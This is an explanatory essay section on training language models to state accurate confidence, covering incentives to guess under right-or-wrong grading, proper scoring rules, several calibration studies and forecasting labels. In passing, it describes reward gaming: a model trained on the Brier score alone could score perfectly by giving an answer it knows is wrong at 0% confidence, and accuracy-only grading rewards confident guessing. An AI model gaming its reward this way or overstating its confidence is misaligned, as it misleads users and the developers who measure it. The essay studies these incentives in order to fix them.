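Most training does little to make a model's stated confidence accurate, so readers have to correct it with past records and outside signals. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. In post-training, developers then adjust the model, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends only on whether an answer is right, nothing pushes the model to report doubt.

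### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues trace confident errors first to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen a person's birthday only once can hardly distinguish the true date from the 364 others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but right-or-wrong grading gives that reply zero points. On 100 questions where a guess has a 20% chance of being right, a model that always guesses scores about 20 points while making about 80 false statements, and a model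 that admits ignorance scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed use this kind of grading.

They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the confidence above which the model should answer. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

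$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). A model with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. With a 70% chance, it expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points and should abstain. A dissent that has the 37% chance of being right from the earlier example would lose about 1.5 points on average.

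*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) tests whether a simple precaution improves a model's score under different grading rules. The model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. On 4,326 short factual questions, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but also its right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the precaution, but with a penalty of one point per wrong answer, it raises GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

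Telling the models about the penalty did not by itself make them careful enough. When the prompt included a penalty of 3 or 9 points, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero without the precaution, so each would have done better by not answering any questions.

The incentive to guess explains why models commit to answers they are unsure of, but not why they contradict experts. On a yes/no question, a model that knows the experts' view and has a 37% chance of being right when it disagrees would score higher on average by repeating their answer. Right-or-wrong grading also doesn't affect the confidence a model reports, because a correct answer earns the same point at 51% confidence as at 99%.

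### Scoring rules that favour the true probability

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the eventual result into a score. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. The Brier score is proper. If an answer's real chance of being right is $p$ and the model states $q$, the expected loss is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the model states, and the second is zero only when $q = p$. For the dissent with a 37% chance of being correct, stating 0.95 has an expected loss of 0.57, and stating 0.37 has an expected loss of 0.23. The difference, 0.34, is the square of 0.58, the amount by which the model overstated its chance of being correct.

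Some penalties that look just as reasonable are not proper. If the loss were the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the result, then for answers that are right 37% of the time, stating 0.37 would give an average loss of 0.47, while stating 0 would give only 0.37. A model trained on this loss would learn to state 0% whenever its chance of being right was below 50% and 100% whenever it was above.

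A model trained on the Brier score alone could also cheat by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which is a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a right answer. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

When the model states its true chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p^2$, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating how likely that is. The logarithmic score, whose penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper, but replacing the Brier score with it can make a deliberate mistake score better than an honest attempt. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate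 mistake at 0% confidence would receive zero.

### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so some questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them. After training, they also tested the model on six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

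Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that models rarely state low confidence, which hinders this kind of training. Reinforcement learning can adjust only what a model produces, so a model that almost never states 0.3 is almost never rewarded for doing so. Three open-weight models gave confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, including wrong ones. After training with the reward of Damani and colleagues, Qwen3-8B still reported only 9.7% less confidence on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, although its accuracy was 39.1% lower.

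CalibSFT is an extra training stage before reinforcement learning, meant to make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each response then gets a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solved a question in 20 of 50 attempts, its right responses get a target of 0.7 and its wrong ones 0.2, which average 0.4 across all 50 responses. The model trains on equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that it gets used to stating low confidence as well as high. It learns only the confidence from wrong responses, not the reasoning.

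The table shows both studies' results. "Familiar" questions are the kind used in training, and "unfamiliar" questions cover other subjects. In Wang and colleagues' study, the model trained on mathematics, and the unfamiliar sets test general knowledge and reading.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar | AUROC, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
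| Damani and colleagues: right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues: with confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Wang and colleagues: right or wrong only | 64.2% | 0.73 | 0.32 | 43.9% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Wang and colleagues: with the same confidence reward | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Wang and colleagues: CalibSFT, then confidence reward | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.71 | 0.18 |

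The confidence reward improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. Training Damani and colleagues' model only on whether its answers were right or wrong had raised its calibration error on unfamiliar subjects from 0.40 to 0.46. The reward also mattered more than the prompt. Asking the model trained without the confidence reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

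The gains shrink on unfamiliar subjects. Even the best results there, from versions of the training not shown in the table, have an average error of 17 points in Wang and colleagues' study and 18 in Damani and colleagues', so answers given 80% confidence could easily be right only a little over 60% of the time. Damani and colleagues also found that, outside the subject of training, their model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers still tended to add up to more than 100%. Calibration can improve on unfamiliar subjects while discrimination gets worse. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning cut the calibration error there from 0.47 to 0.25 by teaching the model to state lower confidence, but the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61, which means the model's confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right.

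*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence. This is the reward of Damani and colleagues, multiplied out. On factual questions that the model mostly got wrong, the calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Before training, 88.6% of the model's errors came with more than 70% confidence, and afterwards 3.9% did. Lowering confidence uniformly would not explain the improvement. The trained model's Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.166, whereas stating 35.8% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.230.

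They also trained a model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. Under these rewards, using the marker gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. After training, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%, and accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. Some of the accuracy gain may come from formatting, because the untrained model gave its final answer in the required form only 59% of the time, while the trained model almost always did. When a model disagrees with an expert, a marker would be more useful to the reader than a single percentage because it shows which step to check.

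These experiments used small models, and a leading model that is already better calibrated may have less to gain.

### When the answer key is the experts' opinion

Calibration training requires knowing which answers are right, and in all three studies a program decided this by comparing the model's answer with a reference answer. The training therefore teaches the model to state the probability that its answer matches the reference answer. For most questions, that is also the probability that its answer is right. When the model disagrees with experts, the two probabilities can differ widely, because people with expert knowledge usually write the reference answers. This reasoning about disagreement is an argument that none of the three studies tested.

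Suppose the answer key always contains the answer that most experts give, and the model knows that answer. The table uses the earlier yes/no examples, in which the model is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the experts'.

| Model's answer | Chance it is right | Chance it matches the key |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with experts who are right 97% of the time | 99.8% | 100% |
| Contradicts them | 37% | 0% |
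| Agrees with experts who are right 80% of the time | 98.7% | 100% |
| Contradicts them | 83% | 0% |

With the reward of Damani and colleagues, a model that contradicts the weaker experts at a well-judged 83% confidence gets 0 − 0.83², or −0.69. If it repeats their answer at 100% confidence, it gets 1. A model trained perfectly on their answer key would never dissent and would be fully confident in every expert mistake. Its measured calibration would also be perfect, because it would be measured against the same key. The penalty of Kalai and colleagues has the same weakness, since with $t = 0.75$ a model loses 3 points for correctly dissenting from a wrong key.

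The strength of the argument depends on whether the answer key's errors are predictable. If the errors are random, a model can't learn which answers are wrong, so training on the earlier key with 5% errors would only make it slightly underconfident on every question. But if a whole field makes the same mistake, its textbooks and papers repeat it, and a model can learn to expect it in the key.

Some evidence suggests that models can learn to report confidence that matches their accuracy. In Gürdal and Torul's study, GPT-5.2 predicted the economists' most common vote better than the economists did, so an answer key made from such votes would be predictable even on contested questions. Training with that key would reward the model for knowing economists' opinions.

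Other evidence suggests that the training teaches models more than what an answer key tends to say. Damani and colleagues trained their model on questions about text passages, yet its calibration improved on average across the six unfamiliar datasets, two of which are mathematics. Knowing what experts believe about the subjects of those passages would not help a model judge its own algebra, so it had probably learned something general about how reliable its reasoning was. Guo and colleagues examined their model's internal state and concluded that the training had sharpened a confidence signal already present after pretraining. Their result fits both explanations because that signal, like the truth classifiers, may only track what people commonly assert.

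Researchers could test this argument by training two copies of a small model, one with a correct answer key and the other with a key that gives the same false answer throughout one narrow topic, such as the boiling point of a group of chemicals. They would then compare the two copies' confidence in the true answers on that topic and on neighbouring ones. If the second copy's confidence dropped only slightly, the concern about expert keys would be much weaker.

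For now, a developer's claim that a model is well calibrated applies only to questions whose answer keys nobody seriously disputes. A trained model that reports 20% confidence when it disagrees with experts may have judged its argument weak, or it may have learned that such disagreement lowers its score in training.

### Labels that don't come from experts

Developers can avoid relying on experts' answer keys by training models on questions that later events resolve. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to forecast events using only information from before a cutoff date, and rewarded it by applying a proper scoring rule to the actual outcomes. The model's Brier score improved by 27% and its calibration error halved. It also forecast better than a version of Qwen seven times its size. Experts' opinions of a forecast don't affect the reward, so a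 correct forecast gets the same reward even if every analyst disagrees with it.

The choice of scoring rule still affects the result. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, trained copies of gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 resolved questions, using a different proper scoring rule for each copy. It then tested them on 965 other questions, using AUROC to measure how well the forecasts ranked events that happened above events that didn't.

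| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| A rule that weights errors near 50% most | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Calibration improved far more than discrimination, as it did in CalibSFT's first stage. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the small differences between the first two rules may be due to chance. The third rule left most of the original miscalibration, although in theory it rewards true probabilities like the others.

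The training algorithm can also make a model overconfident, even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. *AlphaBet* (2026) cites a proof by Bereket and Leskovec that this can happen because of a standard step in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several answers to a question, compares their rewards and, in this step, divides the differences by their spread. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's forecasts are close to 80%. When the event happens, the Brier score pushes the forecasts up slightly, and when it doesn't, the score pushes them down four times as hard. The event happens four times as often as not, so the pushes cancel. Dividing by the spread makes both pushes about equally strong, so the more frequent upward pushes outweigh the downward ones and the forecasts drift toward 100%. Turtel and colleagues left out the division.

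Reusing old events causes two other problems. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts can move toward 0% or 100% after enough passes through the training questions, and suggests stopping training early. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a resolved question may already appear in the model's pretraining text. If it does, training rewards the model for remembering the outcome, and the model learns a confidence it can't justify for events that are still open.

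Experiments and formal proofs could supply labels in the same way. A laboratory could ask a model for the probability that a compound will block a certain protein, run the test, and score the forecast. In mathematics, a model could state its chance of proving a conjecture and then try, with Lean checking the proof. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's 87 forecasts have this form, but they are few compared with the 15,000 problems Damani and colleagues used for their mathematics training. Such labels also measure only the model's ability to find a proof, since a failed attempt is weak evidence that the conjecture is false.

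Many disputes with experts would still have no usable label. Turtel and colleagues use questions that resolve within 7 to 90 days and exclude any that lack an unambiguous answer. Questions such as whether a drug taken for twenty years prevents deaths, or why an economy slowed down, meet neither condition. Some disputes get an answer only for an unrepresentative group. Surgery could settle whether a tendon like Finkelstein's is torn, but surgeons mostly operate on patients whose scans already look bad. A model trained on those results would learn little about scans on which a radiologist and a model disagreed and nobody followed up.

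Training on questions that resolve helps with questions that don't only if calibration carries over. In the two studies that measured this, models trained with the reward of Damani and colleagues had calibration errors two to seven times as large on unfamiliar subjects as on familiar ones. Prediction markets might reduce that problem a little because they record what informed people believed before the outcome was known. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts in *TimeSeek* differed from the market price by more than 20 points about 40% of the time. At that rate, 7,000 resolved market questions would give a developer about 2,800 such disagreements with known outcomes to train on. A model could learn from them when to trust its own forecast over the traders', but nobody has shown that this would carry over to disagreements with experts such as cardiologists.
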